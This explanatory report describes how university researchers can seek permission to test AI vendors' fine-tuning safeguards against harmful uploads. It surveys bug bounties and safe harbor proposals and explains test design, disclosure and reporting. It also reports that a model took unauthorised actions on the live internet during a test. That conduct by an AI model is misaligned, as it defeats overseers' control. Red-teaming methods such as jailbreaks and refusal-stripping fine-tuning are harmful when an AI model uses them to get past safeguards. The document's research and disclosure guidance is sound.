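Anthropic expanded its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, in October 2026. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains, it has three tiers:

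- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. University security teams can apply if they protect systems the university owns or maintains, and so can individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the participant has authority to test. Individual researchers can't currently apply.
- Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations authorised to test high-risk systems such as power grids. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets these members together with the US government.

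Anthropic measured how much the first two tiers changed its safeguards. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges and ran each one five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some stage, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

These schemes are for people who use Claude or GPT to test other systems. They don't authorise anyone to test the vendor's own screening, and a tier with fewer safeguards would be the wrong place to measure how well those safeguards work. But they show that a vendor can identify approved customers and treat their accounts differently, so it could presumably keep the screening on for a research account while turning off automatic suspension.

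### OpenAI's bug bounties

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. By March 2026 it had paid rewards for 409 security vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI raised the rewards in November 2026. The top base reward for an exceptional finding is $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

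OpenAI's bug bounty programme has never suited safety research. As of November 2025, its rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless the problem also has a verifiable security impact on a service the programme covers. They specifically exclude jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. A flaw that let one customer read another's training file would be an ordinary security vulnerability, but a harmful file that got through the screening probably would not.

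In those rules, OpenAI also promises legal protection for research on "model issues" that follows the policy, and says the policy prevails over other agreements if they conflict. These terms could be read as overriding the ban on unsolicited safety testing, but the policy also limits testers to in-scope systems, and OpenAI's current usage policy is a year newer than these rules. A team should ask OpenAI whether the terms override the ban before relying on them.

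OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers three areas:

- Agents, meaning AI products that act on a user's behalf. One example is an attack in which text on a web page takes control of someone's agent and makes it leak their data. The attack must work at least half the time.
- OpenAI's proprietary information, such as outputs that reveal protected details about a model's reasoning.
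- Account and platform integrity, including ways to evade restrictions, suspensions and bans.

OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks excludes jailbreaks and general ways around the content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the rules cover design flaws that let people bypass abuse protections, and that rewards go up to $7,500.

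That is the closest any of OpenAI's bounties comes to fine-tuning. If a team finds that a software fault has left a safety check switched off for a whole class of training jobs, the finding might qualify, because the fault is reproducible and has an obvious fix. If the team instead finds that the screening misses 4 of 40 harmful files with no clear pattern, it has found a real weakness but can't point to a single repair. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI told participants it could not reward "requests for general product improvements", and the second finding looks much more like one of those.

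The possibility of a reward after a test does not give a team permission to begin it. A suspended team also should not treat a programme's interest in ban evasion as permission to finish its uploads from another account.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in biology, but only through private programmes. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and offered the same top reward. OpenAI invited a vetted list of testers and considered new applicants. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

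In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It accepts applications at any time, but participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme now covers GPT-5.6. Participants test what a prompt can extract from a model OpenAI has already trained, so the programme does not involve customers' training files.

### Bounties at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

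Anthropic also separates security from model safety. Its public security policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them. The company runs a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many requests. It offered up to $15,000 for these in 2024 and later raised the maximum to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

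Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists a current maximum reward of $35,000. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the model with the same filters that customers face. Fine-tuning testers need similar authorised access to real safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't offer it for training jobs. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, reports that the company also opened a bounty for hacking-related jailbreaks.

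Google (2023) ruled out rewards for getting a harmful answer that was already available online. Its newer AI bounty, announced in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and other content problems altogether, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The newer bounty covers problems such as data theft or changes to a victim's account through AI features in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

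Microsoft sells fine-tuning of both its own and other companies' models, so its rules matter more to the university team. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* covers consumer versions of Copilot, which people must test through a personal account. Microsoft accepts reports of content problems but doesn't normally reward them. In September 2025, Microsoft removed the "Model Manipulation" category from the reward table. Its severity guide marks content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation, and none of the guide's categories covers fine-tuning uploads.

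Microsoft also tells Copilot testers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If it applied the same rule to fine-tuning, a team that tuned GPT-5 on Microsoft's platform might have to report a failure of the data filter to Microsoft, but send OpenAI any evidence that GPT-5 loses its refusals too easily.

Meta welcomes reports about its language models if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). The programme's current scope keeps that limit and excludes most sites Meta does not own or control, so a Llama model fine-tuned through Microsoft would usually fall outside it. For in-scope tests, Meta's *Terms & conditions* waives any other terms that conflict with the bounty's permission, which is more than most vendors offer.

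| Company and programme | Highest reward | Are harmful answers in scope? | When testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 with bonuses | No | When OpenAI agrees, normally within 90 days |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Only case by case | The security bounty's rules apply |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Yes, on set questions | The non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
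| Anthropic, security | No maximum stated in the policy | No | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | Yes, on set biological questions | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Google, AI products | $20,000 | No | After reasonable notice |
| Microsoft, Copilot | $30,000, or more at its discretion | No | Under its coordinated disclosure rules |
| Meta, all products | $300,000 | No | After Meta has had reasonable time to act |

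No programme in the table invites people to test a fine-tuning service with harmful uploads, but bug bounties can cover ordinary security flaws in such a service. OpenAI includes its API platform among its core products, and Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers, in principle, any cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive data. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products.

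Bounty scopes change, so a team should read the current list of targets on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, Google's full AI rules and Microsoft's rules for Azure before ruling out a bounty. It should look for a sentence that permits harmful training data, since a general reference to "the API" isn't enough.

### Objections to vendor-run programmes

A vendor that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that researcher access programmes were a poor substitute for independent access, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests. The published rules contain no evidence that a vendor has excluded anyone for being critical, but Anthropic does not explain its rejections, so an outsider would struggle to tell if it had.

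OpenAI says that, to prevent fraud, it confirms that applicants and their institutions are legitimate, and Anthropic says it receives too many applications to answer each one. Both concerns are reasonable, especially where the work involves biological weapons. They justify checking identity and experience, but they are a weaker reason for letting the vendor decide which of its safeguards a qualified researcher may examine. An outside panel could choose among applicants after the vendor had verified their identities.

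Confidentiality is a bigger problem for academics, whose work depends on publication. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may say that they took part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. By contrast, from January 2027 Anthropic will normally give other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find before it publishes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

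The comparison is a little unfair, because a software flaw usually has a patch, while a jailbreak for biological questions may still work on other models after one company has blocked it. That is a good reason to keep the prompt secret, but a weaker reason to hide how many testers succeeded or how long they needed. If a vendor can approve favourable results and block the rest, readers will overestimate its safeguards.

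Google is more open to publication, at least for the flaws it accepts. It pays only researchers who notify it before publishing, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic also supports publication in its ordinary security bounty if researchers agree the timing with the company. A fine-tuning programme could do the same, making researchers wait to publish the details but letting them immediately publish the share of files that the service stopped.

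The rewards also favour discrete bugs. OpenAI's largest security payment is about 23 times the $7,500 limit in its Safety Bug Bounty, so a researcher who needs the money has little reason to spend months measuring how often a filter fails. OpenAI says it treats model safety problems separately because they aren't individual bugs it can fix directly and often need substantial research.

In 2024, Google gave three more specific reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell when two people have reported the same one, and there may be infinitely many. Google acknowledged that researchers kept asking for a wider scope, and said it planned to offer grants to selected people to study jailbreaks.

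The second and third reasons apply fairly well to fine-tuning, since someone could submit a thousand slightly different harmful files and ask to be paid for each. The first is less convincing, because a customer can put a tuned model into a product that thousands of people use. All three are reasons not to pay for each report, but a vendor could still permit the research without paying for it.

The biology bounties also show that vendors can reward testers for finding a broad weakness if they define the task carefully. OpenAI uses a fixed set of questions and one clear success condition. A fine-tuning bounty could supply a fixed set of harmful files and pay testers who show that the service repeatably fails to block them, although testers who used only these files would learn little about kinds of harm the vendor had overlooked.

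### Working with a government institute

OpenAI has named the US and UK government AI institutes among the outside organisations that test its models. Such institutes don't work for the vendor and may have secure facilities and specialists in dangerous subjects that a university lacks. They can also publish results that are uncomfortable for the vendor. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* says that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

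The vendor still controls access. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after a badly configured test environment let its models reach other organisations' systems. The pause was reasonable, but an institute with a test due that month would have had to wait.

Public descriptions of this work mostly concern new models before release, whereas a fine-tuning test examines a service already on sale. The university team should ask the institute whether its agreement with the vendor covers customer uploads, whether outside academics can take part, and who approves the final paper. It should also find out whose account the team would use, because the institute's permission may not extend to an account in the university's name.

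### Private copies

A team can avoid the vendor's service by downloading an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-20b or a Llama model, and training it on its own computers. No vendor can then suspend the experiment, and the team can repeat it as often as it likes. The team still has to follow the model's licence and the criminal law. If it rents computers instead, it also has to follow the cloud company's terms.

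Private copies are good for studying how well the model itself resists harmful fine-tuning. The team can change the number of harmful examples or passes through the data, examine the weights and see how quickly refusals disappear. Other researchers can then repeat the work with the same model and settings, which they often can't do with a hosted service that changes without notice.

But a private copy shows nothing about the vendor's screening or enforcement. In a simple model, the chance that a harmful upload ends as a released, weakened model is

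$$P(\text{release}) = P(\text{file passes}) \times P(\text{training weakens model}) \times P(\text{final check misses it})$$

where the second probability applies to files that pass, and the third to models that the training has weakened. A private copy gives an estimate of the second probability only. Suppose that figure is 90%. If a vendor's data filter lets through 5% of harmful files and its final check misses 20% of weakened models, the overall chance is 0.9%. If the two rates are 50% and 80%, it is 36%. The same private result is consistent with both.

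Even the 90% figure may not apply to GPT-4.1, which could be more or less resistant than the open-weight model. The team cannot reproduce the vendor's filter by putting a public moderation tool in front of its private copy, since customers' reports suggest that such tools are a poor substitute. A private experiment also cannot show when a vendor sends a warning or closes an account.

### Choosing a route for the 60 files

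The university team, which still has no permission, could proceed in this order:

1. Separate the questions. "How much do these files weaken a model?" needs only a private copy. "How often does the vendor stop them?" needs the hosted service.
2. Run all 60 files on a private copy. This answers the first question for one model and shows whether the test questions and scoring work. It also gives the team something concrete to show a vendor.
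3. Check the current bounty and research programmes for written permission to upload harmful training data. If one provides it, compare its publication rules with what the team needs for a paper. If none does, continue to the next step.
4. Ask the vendor for written permission. The request should list the categories of harm, the 60 uploads and the questions for the tuned models. It should ask for normal screening, no suspension for the agreed uploads and a fixed date after which the team may publish.
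5. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer by a date the team has set, ask a government institute whether it could run the test or include the team in one of its own.
6. If that fails too, keep all 60 files, including the controls, off the hosted service.

In December 2026, the team has little chance of completing this process at OpenAI before January 6, because OpenAI sets no deadline for answering requests. Microsoft is more practical because its open-weight previews have no announced end date, though the team will still need Microsoft's permission. If the team chooses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on Microsoft's service, it can use the same model for its private copy, which removes one difference between the two experiments.

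Microsoft might agree to only 20 files, all at the milder levels. The team should probably accept if it may publish the result, though it could then make no claim about the more severe files. If Microsoft instead asked for a veto over publication, the team would do better to decline and publish the results from its private copy of Llama. It could report how the 40 harmful files changed that model and that Microsoft had offered access on terms the team could not accept, but it could not estimate how often Microsoft's screening stops such files.

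## Running and reporting a test within the rules

Suppose a vendor has agreed in writing to the university team's 60 uploads. The vendor will leave its ordinary screening on, but it won't promise to keep the account open if its automated systems flag the uploads. The team can now begin, and how it runs the test will determine how useful the results are and how well the team can defend itself if something goes wrong.

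### The written plan

The plan should state the question, the files, their order and the conditions for stopping. It should also define what counts as a rejection, because a service can stop a harmful file at more than one point. Longpre and colleagues (2024) note that outsiders struggle to tell whether a moderation tool, the model or the user interface caused a refusal. The university team will count a file as rejected only if the service refuses it before training. It will count models blocked after training separately, since only accepted files reach that stage.

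The team sorts the 40 harmful files into four levels of severity, with ten files at each level, and uploads them in ten batches. Each batch contains one file from each level and two harmless controls, in random order. The team therefore has results for every level after any batch, whereas if it started with the mildest files and lost the account early, it would learn nothing about the severe ones.

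The team should deposit a dated copy of the plan with the university or a research registry before the first upload. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the team ended the test when the results looked worst for the vendor. The plan is also evidence of good faith, and one written after a complaint would be much less convincing.

### Ethics and legal review

University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. This test has no participants, so a board may decide that the test is outside its remit. The team should get that decision in writing before running the test, because boards rarely approve a study after it has happened and a journal may ask for proof.

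Someone should still consider the people who handle the 400 harmful examples and read the tuned models' answers. The plan can limit their hours and let them decline particular subjects. Without such rules, the most unpleasant work tends to fall on students who feel they can't refuse it.

A lawyer should check the actual files against the vendor's permission and against criminal and export law. A summary isn't enough, since "weapons" could describe a news report or a controlled technical document. Without this review, the team may upload something that the vendor had no power to authorise.

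### Permission and the account

The permission should identify the account by its ID and name a contact who can reach the vendor's enforcement staff. An encouraging email from an engineer may not bind the company, and the people who handle suspensions may never see it. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer, the team should save the request and any reply so it can later show what it asked for.

The test needs its own account so that a suspension doesn't stop colleagues' unrelated projects. The team should register the account under their real names and tell the vendor about it. They should also ask whether enforcement against this account can affect the university's other accounts.

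OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so a team testing its service would have to use an existing organisation and first persuade colleagues to move their work elsewhere.

A dedicated account can also skew the results, because a vendor may more quickly suspect a new customer that uploads only test files than one with years of ordinary business. The test may therefore overstate how quickly the vendor would catch an attacker using an established account.

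### The least harmful data that answers the question

To test whether the filter rejects harassment, the team can use abusive messages to invented people, which work as well as messages to real ones. The team should also keep each harmful file to the ten-example minimum. If someone stole the files, carelessly chosen data could cause the harm that the research was meant to prevent.

The harmless controls should resemble ordinary customer data. A service may refuse that data too, as the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained. If a service rejects 10 of the 40 harmful files and 5 of the 20 controls, it rejects 25% of each, so there is no evidence that it can tell them apart. A team without controls would report only that the filter caught a quarter of the harmful files.

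The team can limit the length of each answer it requests from the tuned models. A few lines often show whether a model has refused, and the team then has no complete set of dangerous instructions to protect. But some models agree at first and then refuse or write nonsense, so the team should check its scoring against full answers to less dangerous questions.

OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless a customer chooses to share it. The team should leave that option off and check for a similar setting at other vendors, or its harmful examples could end up in a future model's training data.

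### How many files to upload

Let *p* be the true share of files like these that the screening rejects. If every upload has the same chance of rejection and no result affects another, the chance that *n* files in a row get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. In the fine-tuning test, a rejection takes the place of the side effect. If the vendor closes the account after 12 harmful uploads and has rejected none of them, the limit is

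$$1 - 0.05^{1/12} = 1 - 0.779 \approx 22\%$$

If all 40 run and the service rejects none, it is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} = 1 - 0.928 \approx 7\%$$

The paper should call these limits one-sided. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) follows the two-sided convention and uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which would raise the limits to about 26% and 9%. As a quick check for more than 30 cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends dividing 3 by the number of cases. This gives 7.5% for 40 uploads but is too rough for 12.

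Twelve uploads can therefore support a strong conclusion if the result is extreme, because a filter that rejects at most 22% of harmful files misses most of them. A middling result is much less informative. If the service rejected 6 of 12, the two-sided 95% range for its rejection rate would run from about 21% to 79%. With 20 of 40, it would narrow to about 34% to 66%.

The team also can't say much about each severity level. Three accepted files at the most severe level give an upper limit of 63% for that level, and accepting all ten would lower it only to 26%.

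All these figures depend on the uploads being independent, which they may not be. If the 12 files are light rewrites of three originals, the team has closer to three results than 12, and the limit is again about 63%. The service accepts or rejects each file as a whole, so it would be wrong to count the 120 examples inside the files as separate trials and report a limit of 2.5%.

The screening can also change during the test, as it apparently did for the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, so the team should compare early and late batches before combining them.

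### When to stop

To find how many uploads it needs, the team can rearrange the formula. To show that the rejection rate is below 10% when every harmful file gets through, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.10)} \approx 28.4$$

or 29 files after rounding up. Its plan could therefore end the test after eight batches if all 32 harmful files have passed. The limit would already be 9%, and the last eight files would lower it only to 7%.

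The team should also stop if:

- the vendor sends a warning or withdraws its permission;
- the uploads slow or crash the service;
- a tuned model produces something that may be illegal to possess;
- the service exposes another customer's data.

Longpre and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers who find exposed data stop, report the problem immediately and delete every copy. Without rules agreed beforehand, the team would have to make these decisions while excited about a result or worried about a deadline.

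### Controlling and deleting the tuned models

A released model that has lost its refusals is dangerous even if only one laboratory can access it. The team should limit access to two or three named people, not connect the model to any product or automated agent, and test it soon after training. If the account's API key leaks, a stranger could use the model, and the vendor would trace the activity to the university.

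Deleting the final model may not be enough, because OpenAI also saves a usable copy, called a checkpoint, after each of the last three passes through the data. If all 40 harmful jobs succeeded and ran for at least three passes, they would leave 120 checkpoints. The team should ask the vendor how to delete these, along with the final models, training files, result files and stored answers.

OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, though the customer can set files to expire automatically. It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The team can therefore report that it deleted everything under its control, but it cannot report that no copies remain.

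If the team deletes the models too early, the vendor can't examine them. A reasonable compromise is to finish the test questions, revoke the team's keys and set a deletion date about 30 days after the report. If the vendor suspends the account before then, the team may be unable to delete anything, so it should ask the vendor in writing to delete the models.

### The log

For each upload, the team should record:

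- the file's severity level and cryptographic hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file;
- the date, time and time zone, and who uploaded it;
- the file ID, job ID, exact model version and region;
- the training settings, including the number of passes and the random seed;
- the stage at which the service stopped the file, if it did, and the exact error message.

OpenAI returns many of these details in the record of each training job. The team should copy them to a university system every day, because a suspension can lock the team out of the vendor's records. Without this log, the vendor can't find the relevant jobs, and the team can't prove which uploads came before a warning and which came after.

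### After a warning or suspension

Suppose the vendor closes the account after the third batch, when the team has uploaded 12 harmful files and six controls. The service has rejected none of the harmful files. The team should:

1. Stop all activity, including scheduled scripts and queued jobs. A program that keeps sending requests overnight could turn an authorised test into access after a ban.
2. Save the notice, the time it arrived and the latest log. OpenAI's safety case record, for example, includes an ID, a date, whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation, and sometimes a reason.
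3. Tell the university's lawyer and anyone whose work shares the account. The lawyer should decide whether a possible dispute requires the team to keep files that it had planned to delete.
4. Appeal through the vendor's official route, attach the written permission and admit the uploads. Hiding them would undermine the claim of good faith.
5. Wait for written permission before resuming, even if the vendor has sent only a warning and left the account open.

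After a suspension, the team must not return to the service through a new account, a colleague's login or an old key, since that could expose it to a legal claim under anti-hacking law. It also should not ask another laboratory to upload the remaining files.

The data filter accepted all 12 harmful files, but the vendor closed the account after 18 uploads. The paper should report both findings, because reporting only the filter's failure would make the service look less protected than it is. But an attacker may need only one weakened model and could have obtained it before the closure, so the paper should also report how many models the service had released by then and how long the team could use them.

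The team can't tell from one closure how quickly the vendor usually acts. Another account might last for three uploads or 100, and the team can't open more accounts unless the vendor agrees. The team should also ask what triggered the closure. Repeated harmful uploads are a likely cause, but the vendor might instead have acted on a billing problem or because an employee recognised the researchers' names. A closure for either of those reasons wouldn't be evidence about the screening.

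### Whom to tell

The tester should report a flaw first to the company that runs the fine-tuning service, because that company controls the filter and can stop further training jobs. If another company developed the base model and the test suggests that the model's refusals are unusually easy to remove, the tester should also tell that developer. Other vendors need a warning only if there is good reason to think they share the flaw.

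Reporters often have to send these warnings themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. The reporting forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for one run by MITRE, a US research organisation.

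Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and how the reporter accessed the model. Recipients want to know whether the flaw is public or soon will be, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that coordinates responses to security flaws, ask for this. The university team should include all these details even if the form has no field for them, along with its job IDs, results and planned publication date.

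Longpre and colleagues also built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that produces a standard report and can send it to several recipients. Users can download the report without storing it on the tool's server. Sending it to several recipients at once could save time, but each extra recipient adds a chance that details of an unfixed flaw will leak. The team should report to the vendor first and involve a coordinator if the vendor doesn't respond or several companies are affected.

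Before sending anything, the team should check what conditions it can attach. OpenAI requires people who use its encrypted form for security incidents to share information "unconditionally". A team that wants an agreement about confidentiality or publication should settle it first.

Reports should never include child sexual abuse material, even as evidence, yet Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this for only one of the 12 systems they surveyed. If a tuned model unexpectedly produces such material, the team should stop testing, avoid making copies and follow legal advice about reporting it.

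### The 90-day wait

Longpre and colleagues (2024) say that researchers usually keep a reported vulnerability confidential for an agreed 90 days. For ordinary software, this gives the company time to write a fix and customers time to install it. The deadline also discourages the company from delaying indefinitely.

A fine-tuning service runs on the vendor's machines, so customers have nothing to install when a flaw is fixed. If someone accidentally switched off a safety check, the vendor might restore it within hours, and a 90-day wait before publishing would be too long. A weak filter may take longer to fix because the vendor has to collect new examples, retrain the filter and make sure it doesn't reject too many good customers. Even then the filter will miss some files, so there may be no clear date for the fix.

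The date can also lose its purpose if the service closes. If a team reported a flaw to OpenAI on December 15, 2026, day 90 would fall on March 15, 2027, more than two months after the company stops accepting training jobs. By then nobody could use the flaw to make a new model there.

A better agreement would set one date for the overall results and another for details that could help an attacker. The team might publish the rejection rate after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor has made a repair, and release the sensitive details only after a successful retest. The vendor could ask for one extension if it explained what work remained, but it shouldn't be able to delay the overall results indefinitely just because its filter is still imperfect.

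This compromise works less well when the overall result is useful to attackers. An attacker who reads that "the service accepted all 12 plainly harmful files" learns that they don't need a clever method. The team could initially leave out the vendor's name, or give the vendor a little longer to add a temporary control, such as human review of suspicious jobs. But customers need to know about a serious weakness, and keeping it secret won't protect them from someone who has already found it.

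The team needs new permission for a retest. If the service rejects all 12 harmful files the second time, the same formula gives a 95% lower limit of about 78% on the new rejection rate. That would be strong evidence of improvement, but the vendor may have adjusted its filter to those files, so the team should use new files of the same kinds.

### Publishing complete and incomplete results

The paper should describe the categories of harm, the severity levels, the dates, the model version and the service's responses. It should leave out the harmful files, the dangerous answers and any details that show how to get data past the screening. Publishing the files' hashes would let a trusted reviewer check later that the files are the ones the team used. Reviewers who need to inspect the files could do so under the university's supervision.

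| What happened | What the team can report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor refused permission | The request, the reply and their dates | How well the screening works |
| The vendor didn't answer | The request and how long the team waited | Whether the vendor would have refused |
| The account closed after 12 harmful files, with none rejected | A rejection rate of at most 22%, and closure after 18 uploads | The results for the other 28 harmful files |
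| All 40 harmful files ran, with none rejected | A rejection rate of at most 7% | The rate for other kinds of harmful data |

For the shortened test, the team should state that it planned 40 harmful uploads and completed 12. It can also give a range for the rejection rate across all 40 that doesn't assume independence. The rate would be 0% if the service would have accepted all 28 remaining files and 70% if it would have rejected them all. The 22% limit is tighter only because it assumes that the 12 uploaded files are representative of the rest.

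A vendor's refusal to permit the test shouldn't count as evidence of weak screening, since the vendor might have refused because of cost, legal advice or a shortage of staff. The refusal is still worth publishing with the exact request, because refusing 60 uploads on a dedicated account is a different decision from refusing unlimited testing.

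## Writing a safe harbor that covers fine-tuning

The university team's written permission covers only that team and one set of 60 uploads, and it does not stop an automated system from closing the account. A safe harbor would protect everyone who follows the vendor's published testing rules. The published drafts handle lawsuits fairly well but account suspensions less well, and none specifies what should happen to a weakened model left over after the test.

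### From software bugs to AI models

Companies that invite outsiders to look for software flaws usually promise not to sue them, because anti-hacking laws are broad enough to cover much of what testers do. In November 2022, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other organisations, launched a standard version of this promise, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2022). A company that adopts it authorises good-faith security research, waives any conflicting terms, and promises not to sue or report researchers. The statement applies by default to new HackerOne programmes. HackerOne compares the shared wording to standard open source licences, which spare people from interpreting a new text each time.

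Researchers and journalists studying social media reported similar problems, including suspended accounts, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of lawsuits. In January 2022, Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a safe harbor for them. As Longpre and colleagues summarise it, the proposal would protect anyone who followed its rules for conducting research and could show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had done so.

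Longpre and 22 co-authors applied the idea to AI in March 2024. They argued that AI developers control access more tightly than social media companies do, because people need an account to use the leading models, and the models' answers are private. A ban from an AI service therefore leaves a researcher with nothing to study, whereas someone banned from a social network can often still read public posts. The group proposed protecting researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits.

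An open letter published with the paper asked AI companies to adopt both. Longpre (2024), in a talk also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, said that about 350 researchers had signed it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the letter's complaint that security research on ordinary software had voluntary and legal protections, while safety research on AI "has few such protections". The researchers stood to benefit from the change, but vendors had to agree to it. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protections.

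### The legal promise

Longpre and colleagues wrote both promises as text that a company could adopt, with US law in mind. In the legal one, the company undertakes not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does research in good faith and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Four specific commitments follow:

1. The company will make no DMCA claim over the bypassing of technical measures that protect the services its policy covers.
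2. It considers the research authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws.
3. It waives anything in its terms or usage policies that would forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research.
4. If someone else takes the researcher to court, it will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

A promise not to sue binds only the company that made it. The second commitment, a clear statement of authorisation, is stronger because it would also help the team against a prosecutor or another plaintiff. The third commitment matters most in practice, because the team's main legal risk is a claim for breach of contract.

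The fourth commitment is weaker than it may look. The paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying", but none of the four commitments requires the company to pay a researcher's damages or legal fees. If Meta sued the university over a test on Microsoft's service, a letter of support from Microsoft would help the university's defense, but Microsoft wouldn't have to pay for that defense.

Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion in their security policies at the time. Such a policy gives researchers little protection, because the company can decide after reading an embarrassing paper that its author did not act in good faith.

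### The promise about accounts

The technical safe harbor is softer. The company will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers who follow its rules. It also promises to:

- allow research even when the results may be against its interests;
- run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals;
- offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse;
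- reinstate researchers whose good-faith work it has penalised.

In their post announcing the paper, Longpre and colleagues explain that a vendor can obstruct a test by banning an account or by limiting how many requests it may send. The university team could lose weeks if the vendor allowed it only one training job a day.

Reinstatement also has to restore more for a fine-tuning account than for a chatbot account. A researcher who gets a chatbot account back can repeat their prompts, but a fine-tuning team loses its tuned models if the vendor deletes them during the suspension. The 2024 text sets no deadline for reinstatement and doesn't cover the account's contents.

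In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy lists, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. Any other duties in the company's rules for security testers still apply.

These duties come from security research, where a tester usually has a bug to report, but a fine-tuning test may not produce one. If the service stops all 40 harmful files, the team has no vulnerability to disclose, but it has still uploaded 40 files that the terms forbid. A safe harbor should protect the team in that case too. Otherwise, the team would be better protected when the vendor's screening failed than when it worked. HackerOne similarly notes in its guide that if researchers get protection only by accepting terms when they submit a report, the status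 of their earlier work is uncertain.

### HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms. It also supports researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. According to HackerOne's guide, the safe harbor covers tests for unintended outputs, safety bypasses and lack of robustness. Companies can adopt it with or without the Gold Standard. A badge then appears on their programme page, and they can't switch the protection off without going through HackerOne.

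HackerOne's guide handles withdrawal better than the 2024 text, because it says a company may not remove protection retroactively. It also says the company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, the guide refers them to best practices and standards, but it names nobody to settle the dispute. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning tests, because few established practices exist for deliberately uploading harmful data.

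The larger weakness is that HackerOne's announcement contains no promise about accounts. An exemption from the terms would make it harder for a vendor to justify suspending a researcher for breaking them. But the vendor might still suspend the account under a different power, such as OpenAI's right to act in a "Security Emergency", and the researcher would then be unable to finish the test, even if protected from a lawsuit.

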